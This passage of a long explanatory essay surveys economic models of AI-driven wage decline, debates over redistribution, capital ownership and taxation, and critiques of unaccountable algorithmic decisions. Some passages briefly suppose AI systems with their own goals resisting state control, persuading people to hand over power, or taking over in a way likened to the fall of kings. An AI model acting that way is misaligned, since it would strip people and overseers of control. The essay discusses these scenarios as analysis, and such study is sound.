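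Most jobs combine several tasks, so a worker can benefit from machines for years before competing with them. Jones notes that there are more radiologists now, and that they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, and automating three quarters of their tasks can raise the value of the remaining quarter. But a self-driving car takes over everything an Uber driver does, so Jones expects drivers' wages to fall.

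The gains and losses could therefore be very uneven. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by the AI company Anthropic, sets out scenarios for the years to 2030. In the most extreme one, output ends up 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Relative to the same baseline, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower, while wages in other occupations grow faster.

How long weak links will last is in dispute. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, after firms have automated the last weak links. These dates depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic, in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool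 which tasks firms had automated in each year.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to different views about such bottlenecks. On the optimists' side, the blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest case Jones considers is 13%, and the gap arises because Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come much earlier. Jones agrees that the eventual effects will be very large, and expects AI to have changed the world much more by 2045 than the internet had by 2020. His argument therefore implies that workers have more time, but it does not show that some weak link will always need a person.

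### Wages that rise and then fall

A weak-link task also pays well only if few people can do it. If machines took over most office work and every displaced clerk tried to become a nurse, hospitals could fill their vacancies at much lower wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model that includes this crowding.

Korinek and Suh split all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures needs very little computation, while walking over rough ground on two legs needs a great deal, although people find it easy. At any moment, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task that machines can do, but the different tasks are complements. New occupations do not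 change the ranking, because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of old tasks. For example, writing instructions for a chatbot combines deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result.

Let Φ be the share of tasks machines can do, K the quantity of machines and other capital, L the quantity of labour and A the level of technology. As long as people do only the tasks that machines cannot, output with σ at one half is

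Y = A/(Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L).

Suppose there are four units of capital for each unit of labour, and A is 1. The equation then gives these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, automation puts plentiful machines to use and lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes an hour of human work more valuable. Once more than about 55% of tasks are automated, wages start to fall because too many people are competing for the tasks that remain. At 80%, so few remain that some workers go back to tasks machines can do, where a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Wages have then lost all their gains, even though a fifth of tasks still need a person.

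The labour share in the table falls from the start, while wages are still rising. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove a related result for a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output. Wages peak at a certain labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Above that level, more automation raises wages even as it lowers labour's share. They think a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, but workers can't rely on this without knowing whether the labour share is still above the level at which wages peak.

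More investment raises the share of tasks that can be automated before wages collapse. With nine units of capital per unit of labour, that share is 90% instead of 80%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which makes workers less scarce, and investment, which makes them scarcer again.

The long-run outcome depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. If it does, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing power, machines will eventually reach that limit and wages will collapse no matter how much people save. If there is no limit, some work will always remain for people, but wages will keep rising only if enough of it is very complex. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow by about 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Their parameters imply that wages would grow fastest if that rate were 9%, and would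 collapse if it stayed above 18%.

In one simulation, full automation takes 20 years, and wages rise slightly before they collapse. In a second, it takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. The parameters imply that wages end up nearly two thirds below their starting level, even though the economy then grows by 18% a year. In a third simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first, then recover from about the ninth year, when investment has made labour scarce again.

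These results rest on the assumption that all workers have the same skills. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, machines overtake people with simpler skills first. If there is no limit to how complex work can be, a shrinking group of the most skilled workers may earn more and more, while nearly everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

Society could also reserve some work for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers, even after machines could do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". Enough of them would keep labour scarce and let wages grow, so the preferences and moral limits Susskind describes could become a source of pay for everyone, but the number needed would be large. Korinek and Suh also consider a government that, starting about 14 years into their 20-year scenario, slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible.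 Wages keep rising, and the economy loses little output at first, but it eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### Machines that do the essential work

In his model of an economy with AGI, Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Growing food, producing energy, doing science and defending the country are probably bottlenecks. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics may be supplementary. In the long run, computers come to do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

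Restrepo explains why people and AI would not each specialise in part of the essential work, even though comparative advantage might suggest that they should. Suppose AI grew all the food and people produced all the energy. As computing power grew, the economy could have a thousand times as much food but hardly any more energy, and the shortage of energy would stop its growth. For growth to continue, AI would have to produce energy as well. This is consistent with trade theory, in which a very large country trading with a very small one may produce both goods, and so set their prices, while the small one specialises.

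AI would set the price of human work in the same way, which is where the wage ceiling in Restrepo's model comes from. People earn most by doing whatever would cost the most computation to replace. In the case where all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo writes total output as

Y = A × (Q + the computation that human work saves),

where A is the output from one more unit of computation and Q is all the economy's computing power. Before AGI, more computers could make people more productive. In this equation the two simply add up, so more computers raise output without raising anyone's wage.

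The cost of computation also limits pay for supplementary work. A florist might keep her job for centuries because nobody wants to use computing power to arrange flowers. But if her pay rose above the cost of the computation that could replace her, somebody would use the computation instead.

Restrepo describes two paths to this economy. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually as they acquire more of it, and total wages rise along the way, although the pay of each group of workers may fall for a time. If knowledge of how to automate a task is scarce, each discovery can cut pay suddenly. Workers with a rare skill may earn a high premium until AI learns the last task that needs it, when their wage drops at once to the value of the computation their work saves.

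The floor under total wages in Restrepo's model is lower than it first appears, because his proof compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. Thompson and colleagues object that workers today are already in a partly automated economy, and that it is unclear whether they would gain from full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers have lost nearly two thirds of their starting pay after the collapse, yet this is consistent with Restrepo's floor because wages are no lower than they would be in an economy without capital.

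Thompson and colleagues also question whether firms would keep paying workers the value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. They think the transition could be slow, and cite a computer vision study that projected human workers would stay cheaper in many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall is much faster, but it covers only the cost of running AI models, not the cost of fitting them into a business.

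Two economists who discussed Restrepo's paper in the newsletter Empiricrafting barely changed their views. Seth Benzell raised his estimate of the probability that real wages will be higher a century after AGI from 70% to 71%. Andrey Fradkin remained agnostic because he thinks wages will depend on the path the economy takes, which is hard to learn about from a model of the distant future.

### Wages below subsistence

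Barnett reaches a much darker conclusion by adding something that investment cannot increase. He treats AGI as extra labour and, in the fuller version of his argument, writes output as

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where L is labour by people and AGI together, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is then a × Y/L.

In the short run, the danger is that AGI multiplies faster than the equipment it works with. Manufacturers can double the world's computing power every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take far longer. If a is 0.6 and labour increases 100-fold while nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. Barnett admits that this overstates the danger, because AGI would also help to build railways and invent better technology, which he thinks could keep wages up for many years.

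His long-run argument concerns land and energy. If c is 0.1 and labour and capital both increase 1,000-fold while land stays fixed, output rises about 500-fold and the wage falls by half. Rent per acre also rises about 500-fold, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology could restore the old wage, but in this equation it would raise rents by the same proportion, so a person who needed as much land as before to grow their food still could not afford it.

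Farmers can learn to grow more on each acre, and since the Industrial Revolution such progress has outpaced population growth. Barnett replies that this cannot continue forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AGI lowers wages.

Human wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. AGI would remove this floor on wages. It needs electricity instead of food, and Barnett expects it eventually to produce more than a person for the same energy. Its owners could then profitably run it for wages too low to feed a person.

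Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. His estimates allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer people. The long-run argument does little to support the 20-year figure, because he believes technology is still far from its physical limits. A wage crash that soon would have to come mainly from AGI multiplying faster than other capital, and he thinks innovation could outweigh this effect.

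### Where the models agree and differ

Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, and Barnett reach different conclusions, but in all three models, once machines can do every task, a worker can earn no more than it would cost a machine to do the same work. None of them predicts that people will be unable to find any work. Jones's weak-links argument is compatible with this because it describes the period before machines can do everything, when automation may still raise wages.

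Once automation is complete, the models differ in whether production needs an input that neither people nor machines can make more of. Restrepo's main model has no such input, so his floor under total wages holds. In Barnett's model, workers would have to outbid AGI for land, and wages have no such floor.

Korinek and Suh test this assumption by adding to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. Wages originally rose forever in their scenario of slow automation and unlimited complexity. With the fixed resource, they peak after about ten years, and after 25 they no longer exceed the return to machines. As capital accumulates, wages can fall below their level in an economy without machines, so Restrepo's floor no longer holds.

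If the model instead lets machines automate research too, technology improves ever faster and wages rise with it, even after workers are no longer scarce. Korinek and Suh expect both automated research and scarce resources to matter, but they did not combine the two in one model, so it is uncertain how long better technology could make up for more expensive land and energy. If it could not, landowners could still live on their rising rents, but people with only their work to sell would have no such income.

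## The argument that people can keep income and votes without work

People who can no longer earn a wage could still live on the income machines generate, if they own shares in the machines or elect governments that tax that income. In *Liberalism Forever*, a paper from August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that democracies would respond to mass job losses in roughly this way, because voters do not want to starve. The unemployed are usually a small minority, but if AI displaced most workers, a majority would want redistribution.

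### The comparison with Marx

Goldstein and Salib think that people who project a harmful trend forward tend to leave out how voters and firms will react to it. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism, including downward pressure on wages and the concentration of capital and power, and expected them to end in a crisis. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his day, and Goldstein and Salib add that inequality fell and political power spread. Markets created new jobs, while elected governments built welfare states and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil. Nobody could have foreseen the details, such as which jobs would replace coal mining.

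But Marx's forecast failed in a period when employers badly needed workers. As Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), land was the scarce resource before the Industrial Revolution, and population growth kept most people close to subsistence. Afterwards labour became the scarce resource, and its average return grew about 20-fold. Machines that could do any human work would end that scarcity.

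British workers also gained political power while their labour was scarce. Most British men could not vote when Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867. They won the vote over the next half-century, when they could also strike. The comparison is therefore good evidence that workers do well when they have both votes and bargaining power, but weaker evidence that votes alone would be enough.

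### Why elected leaders pay for public goods

Goldstein and Salib's case for votes alone draws on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, the winning coalition is about half the voters. In an autocracy, it may be a few generals and officials.

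Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend in a country of 10 million adults. Spending it on roads and clean water would give each adult benefits worth $500. A dictator who depends on 1,000 people can instead give each of them $1 million, and they will prefer the cash. An elected leader who needs 5 million votes could give each of those voters only $200, so roads and clean water would do more to keep them loyal, whether or not they have jobs.

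This theory has two limits that matter for people without wages. It treats food as a private good, so it is better at explaining why democracies build roads than why they would pay everyone an income. It also assumes that a leader who loses the vote has to leave office. Drago and Laine doubt this would hold once machines could do the work of soldiers and officials.

Goldstein and Salib also value elections as a way to correct mistakes. Voters can notice that life is getting worse and vote the government out without understanding the economics of AI. Goldstein and Salib think regular elections will matter even more if rulers come to live much longer or if technology makes bad policies easier to entrench.

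Votes would protect people less if AI systems could vote too. Goldstein and Salib want to give some legal rights to AI systems that have their own goals, but they recognise that giving each AI one vote would let whoever could buy the most computing power create a majority. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that simply do what a person tells them, capping the share of votes the others can cast, or limiting how fast AI systems reproduce. A constitution could prevent a temporary majority from changing such rules.

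### The vote as a promise

Goldstein and Salib use a 2006 model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why a rich minority would accept large transfers. Suppose a lost war has left the army weak, and the poor could probably overthrow the rich this year. The rich would rather pay higher taxes than risk a revolution, so they offer the poor an annual payment. But the poor know the army will recover and the rich can then stop paying. So they reject the offer and revolt while they can, even though the fighting destroys much of the wealth both sides want.

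Extending the vote makes the promise credible. The median voter, who is in the middle of the income ranking, then sets the tax and still sets it after the army has recovered. The rich can take the vote away only with broad consent or through a coup.

In this model, the rich share power because they fear revolt. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the threat of revolt fell to zero, elites would have no special incentive to agree to redistribution, but they are unsure that it will fall. New technology may help states detect plots, but it may also make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, which would give rulers more to fear. States might use AI systems to make human resistance impossible, but those systems may have goals of their own, and poor AI systems might also want redistribution. They add that peaceful ways to settle disputes become more valuable as war becomes more destructive.

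These replies offer little security to people without jobs or weapons. Rulers who fear that citizens will get cheap weapons can buy them off, but they can also watch them more closely. AI systems that bargained for a share of tax revenue would have no obvious reason to bargain for people too. A better reply is that citizens of democracies already have the vote, so nobody needs to frighten the rich into granting it. But somebody could still take it away. A coup would be more tempting if its leaders did not fear a revolt afterwards, so the vote would protect people only as long as other obstacles, such as soldiers who refuse illegal orders, kept coups difficult.

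### Living on capital

Tom Davidson expects property to protect some people even if nobody needs their work. In his exchange with Jan Kulveit, he argued that people would stop earning wages but still own companies, and that AI advisers could invest for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If they did earn wages, competition might leave them little to save, because companies could quickly build more of them until their pay barely covered the computing power they run on. Governments could also tax the AI systems' earnings at more than 50%. Davidson accepts that this would concentrate wealth, since only a small fraction of people own much capital, but argues that the wealth would still belong to humans.

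Kulveit answered that it is hard to own a share of everything while the economy is changing quickly. He relied on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a blog post about the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, yet they lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years, even in countries where the change was peaceful. Much of the growth came from factories and railways that other people built, often starting with a small loan. An index fund, which holds shares in many listed companies, has a similar weakness because it misses the start-ups that may replace those companies.

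Even small losses of ownership add up. If newcomers capture 1% of the original owners' share in each round of investment, the owners hold 99% of the economy after one round, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. If the economy doubled in each round, their wealth would still grow by 98% every time. This is relative disempowerment, and the blog post predicts that most people will live better than they do now while it happens.

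Humanity as a whole loses its share only if the newcomers are AI systems that own property themselves. If people own the new companies, wealth moves from one group of people to another. Davidson saw no reason why competition would favour AI ownership, because a human owner can compete by letting an AI make as much money as possible and then keeping the profit. The blog post's author also sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, and wants to prevent AI populations that can copy and support themselves. A law could help enforce this. The A-corps proposed in *How to Count AIs* could hold property and sign contracts under AI management, but identifiable humans would have to own them.

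David Duvenaud, who joined the exchange, did not think competition would keep AI systems poor. He noted that companies also face competition, but some earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson agreed that competition would probably not be perfect, but thought it might come close.

They also disagreed about how secure property would be. Kulveit argued that people who live on capital depend more heavily on the state, which has to enforce their ownership. Davidson asked why this would be new, since property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud replied that workers can survive a theft. Suppose a nurse loses $40,000 in savings but still earns $60,000 a year. She can live on her salary and replace the money in eight years by saving $5,000 a year. Someone without wages who loses the fund they live on has no income to live on or rebuild it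 with. In a society without wages, a fraud, crash or confiscation could therefore ruin people permanently unless the state or their families helped them.

### Who owns shares and who can buy them

Most people own too few shares to live on. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of American households by wealth held 1.1% of household-owned shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026. The next 40% held 11.6%, down from about 21% in 2002, and the richest tenth held about 87%. If 100 typical households divided $1 million of share income in these proportions, the poorer 50 would get $220 each, the next 40 $2,900 each, and the top ten $87,300 each. Total wealth is less concentrated, but CBS News reported that the richest 1% held 31.7% of it in late 2025, about as much as the bottom 90% combined.

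Good AI advice might preserve this inequality. The blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone's wealth will grow at the same rate, and nobody will be able to catch up by working or founding a business. Davidson's AI investors could then protect modest savings, but could not help someone who starts with no money.

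Duvenaud also pointed to a legal barrier. When he wrote, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with a good adviser. American companies sell many private shares only to "accredited investors". A person can qualify with more than $1 million in wealth excluding their main home, an income above $200,000 a year, a joint income with a spouse above $300,000, or certain professional licences.

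*Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12.6% of people in a nationally representative survey of 6,392 Americans from January 2024 met these tests, mostly through wealth. Only 4.3% of those who qualified said they owned private securities, compared with 1.1% of everyone else. Inflation has slowly widened access, because the income and wealth thresholds have hardly changed since the early 1980s. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to update the definition of an accredited investor, but American Action Forum's *The Accredited Investor Definition* describes the bill's future as uncertain.

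Another participant in the exchange noted that such rules would exclude AI systems at least as often as people. Davidson agreed, and concluded that the rules favour people with access to the best investments over both other people and AI systems. Duvenaud worried that AI systems inside a successful company could multiply quickly and take full advantage of their position.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and ordinary investors can now buy them through a suitable brokerage account (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026). But the company was already worth about $1.5 trillion, and the gains from its earlier growth had gone to its founders, staff and private investors. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading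 debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). The shares sold were a little over 5% of Anthropic's value. Small investors could get up to a fifth of the offering (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), or about 1% of the company.

Such shares are also a risky substitute for a salary. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day and fell 8.5% on their second. SpaceX's stock reached $201.80 in June but had dropped below its $135 offer price by mid-July, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026).

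Shareholders also don't necessarily control what they own. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* reports that Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust whose members own no stock can appoint several directors. Small shareholders in other companies have little influence either, because someone who owns a tiny share of 500 companies lacks the time and information to supervise any one of them. Shareholders would have even less control if AI managers worked faster than any investor could follow, and people might then draw an income from the economy without having any say in it.

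### Replacing taxes on wages

People who own nothing would depend on taxes, and most tax systems would need to change. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. AI then cuts wages to 10 and raises capital income to 90. At the old rates, revenue falls to 3 + 13.5 = 16.5. To collect 24 again, the government must take 21 from capital income, which requires a rate of about 23%.

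That would pay for the existing schools and hospitals but would not replace lost wages. Workers used to take home 42 after tax and now take home 7. To replace the missing 35 as well, the government would have to tax capital at about 62%.

Growth would make this much easier. If output doubled to 200 and labour still received a tenth of it, the old tax rates would raise 33, more than the original 24. A capital tax of about 26% would then pay for the old public services and bring workers' incomes back to 42. This assumes that services cost no more than before and that rents and food prices do not rise, which Barnett's argument about land gives reason to doubt.

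The example is also relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' fear that markets will stop serving people. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution gives ordinary people money to spend, so companies will keep making what those people want, even if AI does the work. This reply is correct but incomplete. In the doubled economy, an income of 42 is 21% of output instead of 42%. People who lived on wages and transfers could buy as much as before, but their share of the market would be halved. To keep their original share, they would need transfers that grew with the economy.

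Capital flight would have the opposite effect. Suppose the government of the original economy raises the rate to 23%, and a third of capital income moves abroad in response. The tax base falls from 90 to 60, and total revenue is 17, barely more than the 16.5 before the increase. Countries could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum rate, or they could tax land, which cannot move. A country that hosts the data centres would also have more power to tax them than one that only buys their services.

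### Basic income and shared ownership

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares how much control over capital citizens would have under several ways a government can redistribute machine income. Universal basic income gives them the least, because they can influence the machines only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. Universal basic services would provide free housing, food and other necessities.

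Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on its citizens' behalf. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to pay for public services. Such a fund would reduce the problem of capital flight, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves. Universal basic capital would go further by giving people their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. People would receive the dividends directly and could vote as shareholders if the shares came with voting rights.

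Trammell and Ho take the idea to an extreme by imagining that each citizen also gets a kill switch for some valuable equipment. People could then shut down capital the way strikers withhold labour. They recognise that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would be very dangerous, and use the example mainly to show that legally owning a machine gives less control over it than having physical power over it.

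Trammell and Ho consider why the state should buy shares for people who could buy them with a basic income. People who are used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from a few very rich people who could use their machines to gain political power. A large fund might also invest more cheaply, and in private companies that small investors cannot reach. An investor's opinion piece in Fortune (2026) uses this last argument to call for an American sovereign wealth fund, and notes that more than 90 countries already have one.

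Davidson suggested that the state tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. A person given $300,000 would receive $12,000 a year at a 4% return. People would depend less on the annual budget because the state would not need to decide each year to redistribute, but a later government could still change the law or seize the accounts.

State ownership could make that danger worse by giving the government an income that doesn't depend on its citizens. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Voters would gain a direct say over the most important machines as long as elections controlled the government, but a ruler no longer bound by elections would already own the laboratories.

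### Oil states

Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens, as happens in some oil states. Goldstein and Salib think this misapplies the theory of the rentier state. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's 1987 account, such a state lives mainly on income from abroad and needs only a few of its people to collect it. A Gulf state that owns its oil doesn't have to tax anyone. A government that taxed private AI companies would still depend on the citizens who own them, and those owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production.

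How many citizens would gain leverage from an owners' strike depends on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib distinguish a world with one government-owned AGI from worlds in which a few companies compete, many people own cheap and capable models, or AI agents own themselves. They expect redistribution to broaden ownership over time. On present ownership figures, though, the government would depend mostly on the richest tenth of households, and an owners' strike would give the rest no leverage.

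Goldstein and Salib do not think broad ownership is essential. If one company owned all the AI, they argue, voters could easily expropriate or regulate it because it would have few owners. They note that democracies have long taxed their highest earners at high rates. But votes alone do not decide policy, because owners can also lobby, fund campaigns or move their companies abroad.

Studies of oil states disagree about how much harm oil money does. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, even after allowing for other differences between the countries. The association also held outside the Middle East and for mineral exports, but not for farm exports. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data going back to the nineteenth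 century. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. In their view, many oil states are dictatorships for reasons that have little to do with oil.

Norway is the best-known exception to the oil curse. Goldstein and Salib argue that its government is responsive because it depends on voters' consent and on private companies that help extract the oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, which makes it a better model for today's rich democracies than Saudi Arabia. But most of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still needs its people's work. Venezuela relied on oil much more heavily. It had been a democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and elected presidents then dismantled that democracy.

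### Soldiers and pensioners

The history of taxing the rich partly supports the view that people gain most when the state needs them. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised top tax rates sharply when they fought wars with mass armies, while extending the vote had little effect by itself. The top US income tax rate, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage explain these increases by fairness, since a state that conscripted the poor to fight could hardly let the rich profit from the war untaxed.

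This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib, because a state with an army of drones would have no conscripts to compensate. Still, people kept some of these gains long after the fighting stopped. The American top tax rate stayed at about 70% or more for over thirty years after the Second World War, although the draft also continued until 1973.

Pensioners are a more encouraging precedent for living without work. Trammell and Ho point out that almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly but also disabled and destitute people. They see no law of nature that would prevent these payments from continuing after AGI. Today each rich taxpayer pays partly because the others support a legal system that punishes tax evasion, and this could continue when the taxpayers own robots.

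Pensioners are in a safer position than a permanently jobless population would be. Most of them worked for decades, and both they and the people who fund their pensions feel they are entitled to the money. Younger voters also expect to grow old themselves, whereas robot owners do not expect to become displaced workers, and many younger voters would otherwise have to support their parents. Disabled and destitute people are perhaps a closer comparison, and Young's account of claimants at the mercy of welfare officials shows that payments can continue while recipients have little power. Still, the elderly show that a large group can stop working and remain influential, at least where its members vote and everyone else hopes to reach the same age.

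### How kings lost their power

Kulveit used the British monarchy to argue that people could keep a formal right to income but lose the power that once went with it. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had much control over these taxes and could spend the money. The office is still named for the king, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent. Humans might similarly remain the official owners of an economy that AI systems run.

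A reader objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The American colonies broke away after a war over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew of these examples. On this account, the history of kings looks less like gradual disempowerment than like a violent AI takeover followed by the surrender of countries that had watched it happen.

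The same reader thought persuasion also played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and some aristocrats who read them came to believe that the people should have more power. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might likewise persuade them to hand over control, though people could pay for AI writers to argue the other side. Another reader traced the decline to a change in the kings' role. Medieval kings settled disputes among powerful lords, who could remove a king they disliked. The case for having a king weakened once monarchs tried to rule without the lords.

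In all these accounts, a legal title was not enough to protect its holder from people who controlled the taxes, the army or public opinion. If the holders lost mainly because of force, displaced workers living on dividends or a basic income would probably see a challenge to their rights coming. But Parliament defeated Charles I with its own army, and the workers might have no army to defend them.

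## The argument that unaccountable decisions are the more urgent harm

Anyone who lives on a basic income depends on the officials who decide who qualifies for it. Governments and companies already use computers to help decide who gets benefits, bail, credit or a job, and some of these decisions have ruined people who had done nothing wrong. Several writers on AI therefore consider unaccountable decisions a more urgent harm than economic displacement. Such harm does not require AI that can replace most workers, and some of the worst cases came from arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand.

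### Legitimacy before distribution

Much research on algorithmic fairness compares how a system treats different groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, argue that people should first settle whether an institution may use such a system at all. Suppose a police force uses facial analysis to track peaceful protesters, and the software makes more mistakes with black faces than with white ones. Correcting the imbalance would only help the police track more protesters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that debating fair shares inside a fundamentally unjust institution is at best a waste of time and at worst a way of making the institution look respectable.

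Bureaucracies following formal rules, rather than individuals acting alone, usually decide who gets a loan or a university place. They often have to give reasons and hear challenges precisely because nobody can see inside an official's head. Software that replaces a bureaucracy can remove those protections. Defenders of automated decisions often point out that human minds are inscrutable and biased too, but this compares the software with a person acting alone rather than with the bureaucracy it replaces.

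What goes wrong depends on what the software automates. Some programs apply rules that people have already written. In one American system for deciding who should get a caregiver, an assessor recorded that a patient had no foot problems, because the patient was an amputee. A human decision-maker could have seen the answer was absurd, but the software had no field for the amputation. Other programs learn to imitate past human judgments, such as teachers' marks, and may reward long words instead of good arguments. A third kind predicts an outcome and bases decisions on the prediction. One American healthcare system chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they received less care, so the program underestimated how much they would benefit.

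### Danaher on rule by algorithm

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. No machine has to seize power for this to happen. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
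2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise would be false if good results were enough to make a procedure legitimate. Danaher thinks procedure matters as well as results, since otherwise a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this led to more accurate verdicts. He also thinks citizens need to know more than what a system is for. If software chooses whom the tax office audits, people should be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they need not understand every detail.

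Danaher supports the second premise with three facts about modern software. Companies and governments keep much of it secret, to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming it. Machine-learning systems find their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. And each program interacts with many others, so understanding one may not be enough. He compares the result to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to any shelf with room. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software.

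He concedes that algorithms bring large benefits. They can find patterns of tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and carefully designed ones may be less biased than officials. He therefore doubts that governments should simply block them, but he also doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer may not understand the output, and if only experts can understand it, citizens will depend on the experts instead.

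Giving everyone a personal AI adviser might even make things worse. In the human-computer chess teams that Danaher describes, top players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. Similarly, if citizens got the best results by deferring to their advisers, they would understand no more than before about how they were governed.

### Lazar on power and explanation

Danaher's argument leaves open who is wronged when an opaque system happens to decide correctly. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks everyone under the system's power can be wronged. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he argues that people must use power for good ends and in the right way, and must have the right to use it.

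Suppose one official allocates all the housing in a town and has so far done it well. If no rules bind the official, the tenants still risk unfair eviction and have no say in what counts as doing it well. Counting the good and bad allocations would miss both problems. Lazar accepts that an emergency may sometimes justify unaccountable power, but thinks such cases should be rare.

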